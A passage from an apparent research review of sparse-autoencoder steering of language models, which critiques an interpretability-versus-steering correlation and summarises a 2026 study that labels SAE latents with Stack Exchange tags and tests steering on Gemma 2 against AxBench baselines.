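The link between interpretability and steering reportedly vanished after selection (τ = −0.069), but this figure compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final steering score. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40. The first gains 200% and the second 100%, yet the second still steers better. The result shows that more interpretable SAEs do not benefit more from selection in percentage terms, but they could still be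 better at steering.

#### A partial reversal in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs because the latents had poor labels. They also consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since developers train models to follow instructions, but they agree that the comparison matters for most practical uses.

Their alternative takes labels from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball":

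1. For every latent and tag, predict that a post has the tag if the latent fires on more than a certain share of its tokens.
2. Score the predictions with a version of F1 that adjusts for how common the tag is. With their settings, if 1% of posts have the tag, a false detection counts about ten times as much as in ordinary F1, so the score favours specific latents.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score.
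4. Keep the 50 best pairs of latents and tags.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested the method on Gemma 2 with existing SAEs from Gemma Scope. Steering with the selected latents came close to LoRA's reference performance on *AxBench*, but prompting was still better. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues used one strength for all of them.

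Jørgensen and Hansen found signs that SAEs with either a low or a high L0 can steer well. High L0 may therefore not explain the poor results of the SAEs in *AxBench*, even though Wang and colleagues found that interpretability predicted steering best at low L0. But Jørgensen and Hansen's method needs only 50 good pairs, so it could succeed with both kinds of SAE even if one contains many more latents useful for steering.
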